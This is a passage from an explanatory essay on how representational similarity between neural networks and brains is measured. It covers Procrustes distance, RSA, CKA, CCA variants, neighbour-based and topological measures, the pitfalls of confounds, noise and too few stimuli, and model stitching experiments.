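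A small Procrustes distance is strong evidence of a shared geometry, because all the distances and angles between patterns must then be nearly the same in both systems. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised codes also limits their average decoding distance, which is how much the outputs of linear decoders for the two codes differ, averaged over many possible tasks. A large average decoding distance therefore rules out a very small Procrustes distance. Neuroscientists use Procrustes alignment to bring different people's brain responses into a common space, a technique called hyperalignment.

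Another reason Williams and colleagues favoured Procrustes is that it is a true metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. If X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, then X can't be far from Z. Some methods of sorting systems into groups rely on this. The usual scores from RSA, CKA and canonical correlation violate the inequality, but they can often be adjusted to satisfy it. For canonical correlation, taking the arccosine of the average correlation is enough.

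They also describe a family of metrics that runs from Procrustes to canonical correlation. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how far to "whiten" each code, which means stretching and squeezing the cloud of patterns until it has the same spread in every direction. With α = 1 there is no whitening, and the angle between A and C stays at 30 degrees. With α = 0 whitening is complete and removes the fourfold stretch, so the angle falls to zero. How similar A and C are therefore depends on how much of the stretch one chooses to ignore.

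### From squares and persimmons to RSA

Another approach compares the relations among representations, so it doesn't need to align units. It goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. In 1970 they argued that the representation of a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations match the relations among the objects.

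Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned this into a method for neuroscience. They wanted to test computer models against brain recordings, but nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue whose activity a brain scanner measures as one number). The same problem arises when comparing two kinds of recording. For any system, however, one can make a table of the distances between its responses to different stimuli. If two systems have seen the same stimuli, the rows and columns of their tables correspond even when their units don't.

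*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, the researcher estimates the activation pattern for each stimulus and records the distance between every pair of patterns in a dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then correlates the two systems' matrices. Each pair of stimuli enters the correlation once, so N stimuli give N(N − 1)/2 distances to compare.

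| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and key | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Cup and shoe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Key and shoe | 5 | 5 | 12.65 |

A and B have the same table, so their RSA score is 1, even though their units correlated poorly. A and C score only about 0.07. Researchers often use the Spearman correlation instead, which compares only the ranking of the distances. This raises the score for A and C to 0.5, because the key and the shoe are still the most distant pair. Comparing ranks is stricter than this example suggests, because a ranking carries very little information with three stimuli but determines the arrangement of the points quite closely with many.

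Whether RSA is invariant to rotation also depends on the distance it uses. The usual choice is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across all the units. RSA with this distance is not invariant to rotation, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey, although Wu, Saha and colleagues describe it as invariant in a more recent comparison of measures. For example, with three units, the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5. A half turn about the first axis changes the second pattern to (0, −1, 0) and the correlation to +0.5, while the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the patterns stays at 1.41. The correlation changes because it subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average. RSA with Euclidean distance is invariant to every rotation.

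A high RSA score supports the claim that two systems represent similar distinctions among the stimuli, including which distinctions are large and which are small. This is a stronger claim than that both systems contain the same information. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that a decoder can separate two categories in many different geometries. Each category might form a tight cluster, or all the items might form a single cloud with a boundary running through it. A later brain region could treat the members of a category alike more easily in the first geometry than in the second. RSA between two brains only compares their representations with each other, whereas Shepard and Chipman's isomorphism also requires a match with the relations among the objects themselves. Two brains could therefore have similar representations that both fail to match those relations.

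Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a close relative of RSA that is more common in machine learning. In its standard linear form, it starts from a table of dot products instead of distances. The researcher centres each code and multiplies every pair of patterns entry by entry, adding up the products. If K and L are the resulting tables for the two systems, then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩),

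where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying corresponding entries of the two tables and adding everything up. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if one rotates a code, shifts it or multiplies all its responses by the same number.

CKA is 1 between A and B and 0.72 between A and C, whereas RSA gave only 0.07 for A and C. Yet the two methods are nearly the same. Squaring the distances in a dissimilarity matrix and then centring its rows and columns gives CKA's table multiplied by −2, and with suitable centring the two scores become identical. The gap between 0.07 and 0.72 comes from seemingly minor choices, such as whether to square the distances and what to subtract before comparing. A score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that two codes are 72% the same, and one measure's score can't be used to predict another's. CKA is also biased when there are few stimuli.

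### Allowing any linear map

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, which Roeder and colleagues used to test their theorem, ignores stretching as well as rotation. It starts from the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums, one from each system:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv),

where w and v are lists of weights. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. The score is the average of these correlations. Between A and C it is 1, because dividing C's first axis by four gives A exactly. Between A and B it is also 1.

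With plenty of stimuli, a score of 1 means that the two codes support the same linear readouts. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues guarantees only this. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced a variant of CCA for neural networks, defended the same standard by arguing that the next layer could undo any linear map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that linear maps affect training. Braun and colleagues' results on small weights and noise support this objection.

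CCA also gives every dimension the same weight, even one that carries little of the activity and may be mostly noise. Two variants address this. Singular value CCA (SVCCA) first discards the weakest directions in each code, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. This gives up some of CCA's invariance. If C's first axis were stretched twentyfold instead of fourfold, its weaker direction would hold only about 0.3% of the variance, and SVCCA would discard it. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but takes a weighted average, Σαᵢρᵢ, where αᵢ depends on how strongly the i-th sum is related to the original units of X. Since only X determines the weights, swapping the two systems can change the score. According to Klabunde and colleagues, plain CCA is invariant to all affine maps, but neither variant is.

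Linear predictivity, a common way of comparing models with brains, asks how well one code predicts the other. The researcher finds the matrix W that brings XW as close as possible to Y and calculates

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²,

with both codes centred. Some researchers instead report the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over units. Either way, the direction matters. Suppose that code D is the same as A except that its second unit has gone silent, so the cup and the shoe both produce (0, 0). A predicts D perfectly. D predicts A with an R² of only 0.52, since its one working unit accounts for all the variance of A's first unit but just a quarter of the variance of the second. A high score in one direction is evidence that the predicted code contains little that a linear readout couldn't get from the other, but the predicting code may contain a great deal more.

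The perfect linear match between A and C is not evidence that the codes are similar, however. To predict one unit of C from A, the fit can adjust two weights and a constant, and it has only three values to match. An exact fit therefore exists between any two codes with two units and three stimuli, provided the points in each code don't lie on a line. If the shoe in C moved to (−7, 100), a linear map with a shift would still turn C into A, and CCA would still give 1. Large systems have the same problem whenever they have at least as many independent units as stimuli, which is common in neuroscience.

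The remedy is to test the map on stimuli that were not used to fit it. Suppose the researcher adds a glove, and code A places it at (3, 4). The map fitted to the first three stimuli predicts that C will place it at (12, 4). If C does, this supports the map, because the match was not guaranteed. If C places the glove at (2, 9), the codes are not related by a linear map, and the first three stimuli fit perfectly only because there were too few of them to test it. This is why the definition of linear predictivity should require new stimuli. Model stitching goes further by checking whether the rest of a network can use the translated patterns.

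A stretch may also matter to whatever reads the code, even if a linear readout could undo it. A measure called GULP accounts for this by fitting ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to both codes and finding the target on which their predictions differ most. Without the penalty, GULP ignores all affine maps, as CCA does. With the penalty, A and C differ because reading the first unit takes smaller weights in C than in A. Real neurons and trained networks plausibly face similar limits on their weights, so two codes may not be equivalent just because a linear map connects them.

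### Neighbours and holes

Unlike all the measures so far, nearest-neighbour agreement depends on neither exact distances nor linear maps. For each stimulus, the researcher lists its k closest neighbours in each system and counts how many appear on both lists. The key and the shoe each have the cup as their nearest neighbour in both A and C, but the cup's nearest neighbour is the key in A and the shoe in C. With k = 1, A and C therefore agree on two of the three stimuli. With k = 2 they would agree completely, because each stimulus has only two possible neighbours.

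The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives a slightly different formula, the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct stimuli across the two lists. Two lists of ten that have five stimuli in common share half their neighbours, but their Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or about 0.33. Neither formula depends on the order of the neighbours, though some variants do. The usual measure of closeness is the angle between patterns, but this example uses ordinary distance because a pattern at (0, 0) has no direction.

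Neighbour agreement does not fit the ordering from strict to loose. The stretch from A to C changes the cup's nearest neighbour, but CCA ignores it. Yet bending a code into a curve, or moving two distant clusters further apart, can leave every item's neighbours unchanged, even though a linear map may not be able to reverse the change. A high score is therefore evidence that the same things are most alike in both systems, but not that the larger groups are arranged in the same way. Two systems could both place cats next to dogs, while one places animals closer to plants and the other places them closer to vehicles.

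Topological measures look for features such as separate pieces and holes, which survive bending and stretching as long as nothing is torn or glued together. A typical method places a ball around each pattern and lets the balls grow. As they overlap, pieces merge and holes appear and later fill in. Features that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably reflect the real shape of the code. This method can distinguish the torus from the filled disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks for modular addition, because the surface of a torus has two independent loops that can't shrink to a point and the disc has none. In practice, though, stretching a code can change the score, because the distances between patterns determine when the balls overlap. The survey lists the topological measures as invariant to rotation, shifts and overall scaling but not to general linear maps.

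Some of them also ignore which stimulus produces which pattern. The Geometry Score counts the holes in each code separately, using thousands of random samples of patterns, and then compares the counts. Swapping the patterns for cats and spaceships would leave the shape of the cloud unchanged, and so would not affect the score. Neither would Dennett's random reassignment of numbers to light-bulb patterns. Representation Topology Divergence instead checks whether the same stimuli join up in both codes as the distance threshold rises. Only a measure that matches stimuli across codes in this way can support a claim that two systems organise the same things in the same way.

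For the three codes, the measures give the following results.

| Measure | Main changes it ignores | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching, by distance | Reordering units | 7.07 apart | 9 apart |
| One-to-one matching, by average correlation | Reordering, shifting and rescaling units | 0 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection | 0 apart | 9 apart |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale | 1 | 0.07 |
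| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale | 1 | 0.72 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shift | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement, k = 1 | Anything that preserves nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.67 |

### Which measures recover known groups

Toy codes can show how the measures differ but not which of them is most useful. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested seven measures on 35 vision models with known groupings. The models were all trained on the same collection of photographs and were sorted into families by design and training method. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, and others were transformers. Some models of each type learned from labelled pictures, while others were self-supervised, meaning they learned without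 labels. Two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin, formed families of their own. The criterion was that a good measure should rate models of the same family as more similar than models of different families.

The main score for how well a measure separates the families was d′. It is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by a typical spread of the two sets of similarities. A d′ of zero means the measure doesn't separate the families at all.

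| Measure | d′ for families of vision models |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the three methods that fit a direct mapping from one code to the other, the families become harder to separate as the mapping becomes more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity. Wu and colleagues suggest that more flexible mappings erase the features that distinguish the families. This is plausible, but flexibility can't be the whole explanation. CKA ignores rotations, as Procrustes does, yet it separates the families better than soft matching, which allows no rotation.

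The table also does not rank how good the measures are in general. If all the models contain much the same linearly readable information, linear predictivity should give high scores across families, and its low d′ would correctly reflect what the families share. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility, along with the alternatives that the measures are at fault or that the task forces the similarity, and leave the question open. Their results do establish that how a model was built and trained shows up more clearly in its geometry and in the responses of its individual units than in what a linear readout can recover.

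The brain data were recordings from ten visual regions in four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs in a scanner. A good measure should match a region in one person with the same region in another, and separate it from other regions. The researchers compared regions only between people, because a scanner blurs the signals of neighbouring regions within one brain and makes them look more alike than they are. They left out SVCCA and PWCCA, whose scores were all too high because there were so many voxels relative to the number of pictures, which is the three-stimulus problem on a larger scale. The remaining measures followed much the same pattern as in the models. Those that preserve geometry or the responses of single units separated the regions better than those that allow looser mappings. RSA and CKA also came closest to recovering the known order of processing, from the first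 visual area to the higher ones.

Wu and colleagues combined the measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. Each measure yields a network whose nodes are the models and whose links are stronger between more similar models. The method repeatedly updates each network by passing the average of the others through that network's strongest links. This strengthens links that several measures support and suppresses weak links that only one supports. For the vision models, the fused network had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. For the brain regions, its d′ was 21.45, and the best single measure reached less than about a quarter of that. Simply averaging the measures gave no comparable improvement.

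Part of this gain may come from smoothing rather than from combining different kinds of evidence. Repeatedly passing similarities through each system's closest neighbours tends to make the members of a cluster look more alike, and that alone raises d′. Comparing the result with a plain average doesn't rule this out, because averaging involves no such smoothing. A better control would apply the same smoothing to RSA alone and measure how much of the gain remained.

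The fused network did produce some groupings that its designers hadn't built in. Self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised transformers than to convolutional networks of the same design trained with labels, so the training method seemed to matter more than the architecture. But self-supervised models trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture grouped with the two hybrid designs. On a different set of test pictures, the supervised groups stayed the same while the self-supervised ones changed, so the finer groupings depend partly on the pictures used.

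A fused score is also harder to interpret than the individual measures it combines. RSA can show that two models have similar representational distances, and soft matching can show that they have similar units, but a strong link in the fused network shows only that several kinds of evidence suggest similarity. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using the individual measures to work out which properties two systems share. The method also uses the systems' neighbours, so the strength of a fused link depends on which other systems are in the collection, and fusion can't replace a direct comparison when there are only two codes.

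## How similarity scores can mislead

Even when a measure ignores the right changes, its score depends on which stimuli the researcher used and how many, how noisy the data were, and how much fitting came before the comparison. Any of these can make unrelated codes look alike or related codes look different.

### Features that vary together

Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. A researcher shows both systems a glossy balloon, a light bulb and a dog. The balloon and the bulb are alike in both shine and shape, and the dog differs from them in both. The two dissimilarity matrices therefore agree and the RSA score is high, although the systems respond to different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

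In their simplest demonstration, each object is a pair of numbers. One system judges two objects by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them, measured from the origin. Birds and bicycles formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart and also lie in different directions. Both systems separated the clusters, and the systems' geometries correlated strongly. Dogs and aeroplanes formed clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction. Only the distance-based system could separate these, so the correlation was low, even though both systems were unchanged.

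Dujmović and colleagues then trained copies of an image classifier, VGG-16, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They trained one copy on ordinary photographs and the others on photographs that each had a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These other networks came to rely completely on the pixel, classifying marked photographs perfectly and unmarked ones at about chance. The network trained on ordinary photographs ignored the pixel.

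In one version, the distances between the ten pixel positions closely followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On marked photographs, the RSA score between this pixel-reading network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not follow those distances or when the photographs had no pixel. The same method worked with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A network that read only a small white patch matched the geometry of the monkeys' neural responses as well as a network trained on natural images, even though the monkeys had never seen the patches.

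A confound can produce a misleading score without copying a brain's geometry exactly. In a final study, the researchers ignored the brain data and positioned the pixels according to the obvious hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near one another and faces nearer to faces than to bodies. Over 92 test pictures, networks that read these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as normally trained ones did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Colour or texture could follow the same hierarchy in real photographs, so the problem is plausible in practice, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that a confound explains any published result. The pixel-reading networks do share the hierarchy with the brain, but it would be a mistake to infer that they get it from the same features.

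### Too few inputs for the number of units

CKA can be high even when two systems have nothing in common. It compares two tables, one for each system, containing the dot products between the system's response patterns to different stimuli. Each diagonal entry is a pattern's dot product with itself, which is a sum of squares and so grows with every unit added. In the other entries, positive and negative products largely cancel if the patterns are unrelated. With many more units than stimuli, both tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and comparatively small ones everywhere else, so they match.

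For two tables of random numbers with N stimuli and P₁ and P₂ units, the score is approximately

CKA ≈ √(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1)).

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random code with 1,024 units for 1,024 stimuli to other random codes with 10 to 250,000 units. By the formula, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of units in the other code increases, and two unrelated codes with 250,000 units each would score 0.996.

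This also distorts comparisons between brain regions. In the scans that Murphy and colleagues used, people saw 720 pictures, and the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, compared with 112 for the left fusiform face area. If the voxel responses were replaced with random numbers and compared with a very wide network layer, the formula would give about 0.76 for the visual cortex and 0.37 for the face area. The visual cortex would look about twice as similar to the layer just because it has more voxels.

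The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonal to zero and changes the centring to allow for this. If a is an off-diagonal entry in a table for n stimuli, its corrected value is

a − R/(n − 2) − C/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where R and C are the sums of its row and column and T is the sum of the whole table. The rest of the calculation is as before. The score can now be negative, and it stays close to zero for unrelated codes. With only three stimuli, though, every corrected entry is zero, so the 0.72 between codes A and C has no debiased counterpart. The only solution there is to use more stimuli.

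Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of three people, and with magnetic recordings (MEG) of three people who had seen 1,854 pictures. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for the scans and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched scans, where it also showed the known tendency of early visual regions to match early network layers. For MEG, it was zero even with the correct matching. The MEG signals and the networks may still have something in common, since Murphy and colleagues expect cleaner recordings to make a match easier to detect.

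### Noise in the recordings and in the training data

Noise in a recording usually makes two patterns look further apart than they are. Suppose a unit responds identically to a cup and a key, but noise makes the measured difference +1 or −1, equally often. The squared difference is always 1, although the true value is 0. A cross-validated distance avoids this bias by multiplying the differences measured in two separate runs. The product is +1 or −1 equally often, so it averages to 0. Without cross-validation, if every stimulus is equally noisy, the noise adds the same amount to every squared distance and leaves their order intact. If some stimuli are noisier, or if the noise in successive trials is correlated, the order can change, and the RSA score changes with it.

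Shared noise can also raise a score. If a researcher records two brain regions in the same trials, background fluctuations that affect both regions make their geometries look more alike. Using different trials for each region removes this effect.

Noise in the training data is a different problem, because it changes the codes themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on the same task, giving each network its own examples with their own random errors. They measured how well the nearest neighbours in one network's hidden layer predict the neighbours in the other's. For a two-layer linear network they could derive the result exactly. It depends on the correlation ρ between what the two networks learn:

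ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the strength of the true relationship divided by the strength of the errors, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs to the network.

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) always makes the networks more alike, but adding examples can make them less alike. With 200 inputs and an SNR of 10, the formula gives a correlation of 0.54 for 150 examples and 0.91 for 400, but the correlation falls to zero as the number of examples approaches 200. With 200 examples, there are just enough to determine every weight, so each network has to fit its errors exactly and greatly magnifies some of them. The networks' codes diverge because their errors differ. With more examples the errors average out, and with fewer the network can fit them using smaller weights.

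The derivation assumes that the inputs in both training sets vary along the same directions, but simulations matched its predictions. Umar and Laio also report such a dip in nonlinear networks and in classifiers trained on real data, with the share of wrong labels acting as the noise. They found that networks that do better on new data don't necessarily have more similar codes. A low score in these cases is correct, because the codes are different. But a researcher who saw only the score might attribute the difference to the networks' design or conclude that the networks had learned different tasks, and no improvement in the measurement would correct that mistake.

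### Features that take up little of the activity

A system may depend equally on two features even though one accounts for far more of its activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and found large imbalances like this even after the networks had learned every feature. Features that were simple, learned early or common in the training data tended to account for more of the activity.

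*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that classified strings of zeros and ones by two independent features. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs, and the hard one was a strongly nonlinear function. The network classified new strings without error on both features, using a simple linear readout from the last hidden layer for each. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. The paper discusses what this difference means for comparing systems.

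Most measures of geometry reflect this imbalance. When two features vary independently and along separate directions, the squared distance between two patterns is the sum of the features' contributions. A feature with a tenth of the other's variance therefore contributes about a tenth as much to the average squared distance. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare the network that did both tasks with networks that did only one. The two-task network looked very similar to those that did only the easy task and very different from those that did only the hard one.

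This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

It's debatable whether this is an error, since the easy feature does dominate the code and RSA is meant to describe the code. Lampinen and colleagues grant that the imbalance is real and has consequences, such as affecting how large a disturbance it takes to change the network's behaviour. They object to inferring from the score which functions two systems compute. That objection seems logically sound to me, since the networks in their experiment computed the hard feature just as reliably as the easy one. CCA gives every direction the same weight, but this isn't obviously better. The network had two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer made no difference to its behaviour.

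### Low scores between networks that do the same thing

Hard features also cause the opposite error, in which systems that do the same thing get a low score. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each of the following networks gets every case right with two ReLU units.

| Inputs | Answer | Hidden pattern, first network | Hidden pattern, second network |
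|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The first network's units calculate the first input minus the second and the second minus the first, and its readout adds the two units. The second network's units calculate the sum of the inputs and that sum minus 1, and its readout subtracts twice the second unit from the first. "Neither" and "both" produce the same pattern in the first network but the two patterns furthest apart in the second, where the two cases with a single 1 are identical. The RSA score, using Euclidean distances, is −0.89. The two linear readouts still give the same answers, even though no map of any kind can turn either code into the other, because each has lost a distinction that the other keeps.

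Lampinen and colleagues found this in trained networks too. In RSA, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. A researcher who matched networks by these scores would have paired some trained on the hard tasks with networks that could not do those tasks.

Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and others, who altered a single network to raise or lower its CKA similarity score without changing its behaviour. This agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks can keep the same outputs while their hidden geometry changes.

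An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the result of any step gives exactly what the ordinary calculation would have produced. Two computers with different keys could therefore carry out the same calculation step by step, and the usual similarity measures would probably all miss it. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push brains and trained networks towards simpler codes. Still, the example shows that a low score alone can't rule out a shared computation.

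### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often adjust a model before comparing it with people, for example by fitting a linear map from the model's patterns to human responses. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that fits best after this adjustment is the one most like the source of the data. They used 4.5 million human judgments, in each of which a person saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. For each of 20 vision models, they fitted a full matrix of weights to make the two photographs the person had not picked the most similar pair.

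Avitan and Golan then used each fitted model in place of the human participants. The model produced artificial answers, with enough randomness to match the 67.8% rate at which real people agree with the majority. The researchers fitted all 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers, to this artificial data, starting again from each model's original patterns. The winner was the model that best predicted answers about photographs not used in the fitting. They ran this test 600 times for each size of data set. With more data, the model that had produced the answers won more often, but its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of answers.

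Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the method is far from useless. But the errors were systematic, and some models tended to score highest on data that others had produced. Testing on new photographs catches a fit that depends on chance patterns in the training data. It doesn't stop a flexible map from giving one model the geometry of another, because that change can carry over to new photographs. For example, a single stretch turns code A from the previous section into code C for any number of stimuli. Avitan and Golan traced the misidentifications mainly to how much the fitting changed a model's geometry, and also to how many dimensions the fitted code effectively used.

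Real comparisons are probably less reliable than the 80% result, because the simulations always included the true source among the candidates, whereas no existing vision model is a copy of the human visual system. Avitan and Golan describe earlier tests by Han and colleagues on noise-free network activations. CKA ranked the true network first when it was among the candidates, but when it wasn't, CKA didn't reliably distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. However, the 80% result came from simulated choices, and flexible fits to neural recordings may behave differently.

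Less flexible fitting makes the true source easier to identify but predicts human answers less accurately. Accurate prediction may be all that matters for a brain-computer interface, but a model that predicts best because fitting can easily reshape it is the wrong explanation of how people see.

### Testing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies deals with a particular source of error.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
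|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | Scores inflated by too few stimuli | Confounded stimuli, dominant features |
| Cross-validated distances | Distances inflated by recording noise | Confounded stimuli, dominant features |
| Testing a fit on new stimuli | Fits to accidents in the data | Models that are easy to reshape, confounds present in every stimulus |
| Noise ceiling | Blaming a model for noise in the data | Models that reach the ceiling for the wrong reason |
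| Stimuli on which hypotheses disagree | Confounds that the researcher suspects | Confounds that nobody has thought of |
| Benchmarks with known differences | Measures that miss those differences | Kinds of difference that the benchmark leaves out |

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model could get, given the noise in the data. Researchers often estimate it from how well one person's responses predict another's, which treats every difference between people as noise. If people compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, as the two "exclusive or" networks do, the ceiling will be too low, and a model could reach it without computing that feature. Similarly, in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on easy tasks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched one another. A high ceiling can also mislead, since Dujmović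 and colleagues' pixel-reading classifier came close to one.

The most direct way to address confounds is to choose stimuli for which two explanations make different predictions. In the shine and shape example, a chrome dog and a matt light bulb would be enough to separate the two systems. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such experiments, including those using the "controversial stimuli" of Golan and colleagues, chosen because models make conflicting predictions about them. But researchers have to suspect a confound before they can design stimuli to test it, and natural photographs contain far too many features to test them all. A small set of stimuli also brings back the problem of too few inputs, so it needs a debiased measure.

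Researchers can also change the activity inside a system and see whether its behaviour changes. This can confirm that a feature matters, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose which features to test with the same variance-based tools that overlook weak ones. Changing one feature strongly can also mask the effects of others that normally contribute. Lampinen's team recommends first describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, because behaviour that the known features can't explain suggests that the analysis has missed something. This is feasible for a network with two outputs but much harder for an animal.

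The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using networks trained on images, language and graphs (data about which items are linked to which). It covers 14 network designs and seven data sets, according to *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026). One test checks whether a measure's scores follow differences in accuracy between networks, and another checks whether they follow differences in output.

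Khandait and Gerken used *ReSi* to test new variants of CKA. They convert each table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from one stimulus to another. Taking more steps compares wider neighbourhoods. They also combine the walks from several layers to compare whole networks instead of single layers. They report the best results so far on the accuracy and output tests for both language and vision.

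A measure that does well on these two tests is more useful for predicting whether networks behave alike, but it doesn't necessarily describe their codes more accurately. An accurate measure of geometry should give the two "exclusive or" networks a low score, and it would then fail a test based on their outputs. *ReSi* also compares only networks that work with the same kind of data, so its results may not apply to comparisons between an image model and a language model, or between a network and a brain.

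## Fitting a translation between two codes

A high similarity score doesn't establish that one system could use the other's patterns. Researchers can test this by converting one system's patterns into the other's code and passing them to whatever normally processes that code. This is like giving the mechanic in Leeds a translation of the Chinese manual and checking whether the pump works afterwards. Whether this test is stricter than a similarity score depends largely on how the researchers obtained the translation.

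### Joining two networks

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. The researcher takes two trained networks, freezes their weights, and feeds the early layers of one (the sender) through a small connector into the late layers of the other (the receiver). For an input x, the stitched network calculates

G(T(F(x))),

where F stands for the sender's early layers, T for the connector and G for the receiver's late layers. Only the connector trains. It is normally an affine map, because a more powerful connector could learn the task by itself.

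In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together networks that had learned the same task under different settings, and the combined networks lost very little accuracy. They argued that two networks of the same design could not be stitched this well if their internal representations were very different. The result therefore looked like evidence that good networks learn much the same thing.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), by Csiszárik and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to fit the connector. Direct matching brings T(F(x)) as close as possible to the pattern the receiver's own early layers produce for x. Task loss matching trains T until the stitched network gives the right answers, or the same answers as the receiver. Most researchers have used task loss matching, which is more permissive because it allows any pattern that leads the receiver to the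 right answer, including patterns the receiver would never produce on its own.

### Stitching colour patches and random noise

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise greyscale handwritten digits and another to name the colour of plain patches. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using only colour patches to train and test the connector. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on the patches, wherever the researchers joined the two.

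They then replaced the sending network with artificial activation patterns, made by picking a random point for each class and scattering noise around it. A connector could feed these patterns into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the patterns entered at either of the two earliest points, but 97% at the third and 100% at the last three. The ImageNet network's accuracy on real photographs is 76%. In another test, they fed activations from a network trained on photographs into one trained on birdsong. The stitched network reached 88% on the photographs when the join came just before the last layer, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task.

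Smith and colleagues think these stitches work mainly because the sender's patterns form clear clusters, and a geometric argument supports this explanation. Suppose the patterns form ten tight clusters in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Unless the cluster centres line up in a special way, an affine map can send them to any ten places. The connector therefore only has to send each cluster to a place that the receiver labels correctly, such as red to 0 and green to 1. New inputs fall into the same ten clusters, so testing on them doesn't show whether the connector has done more than match clusters. This is the same problem as having too few stimuli, described earlier, except that the clusters are now what is too few. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise so that the clusters overlapped.

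Smith and colleagues accept that their test departs from the original method, because Bansal and colleagues never trained a connector on a task that the receiver hadn't learned. A defender of stitching could object to the test on those grounds. But Smith and colleagues had also tested digits on coloured backgrounds, where colour and digit always went together, and networks that relied on colour still stitched successfully into one that relied on shape. Some information about shape could have passed through the colour networks in that test, so they then removed the digits entirely.

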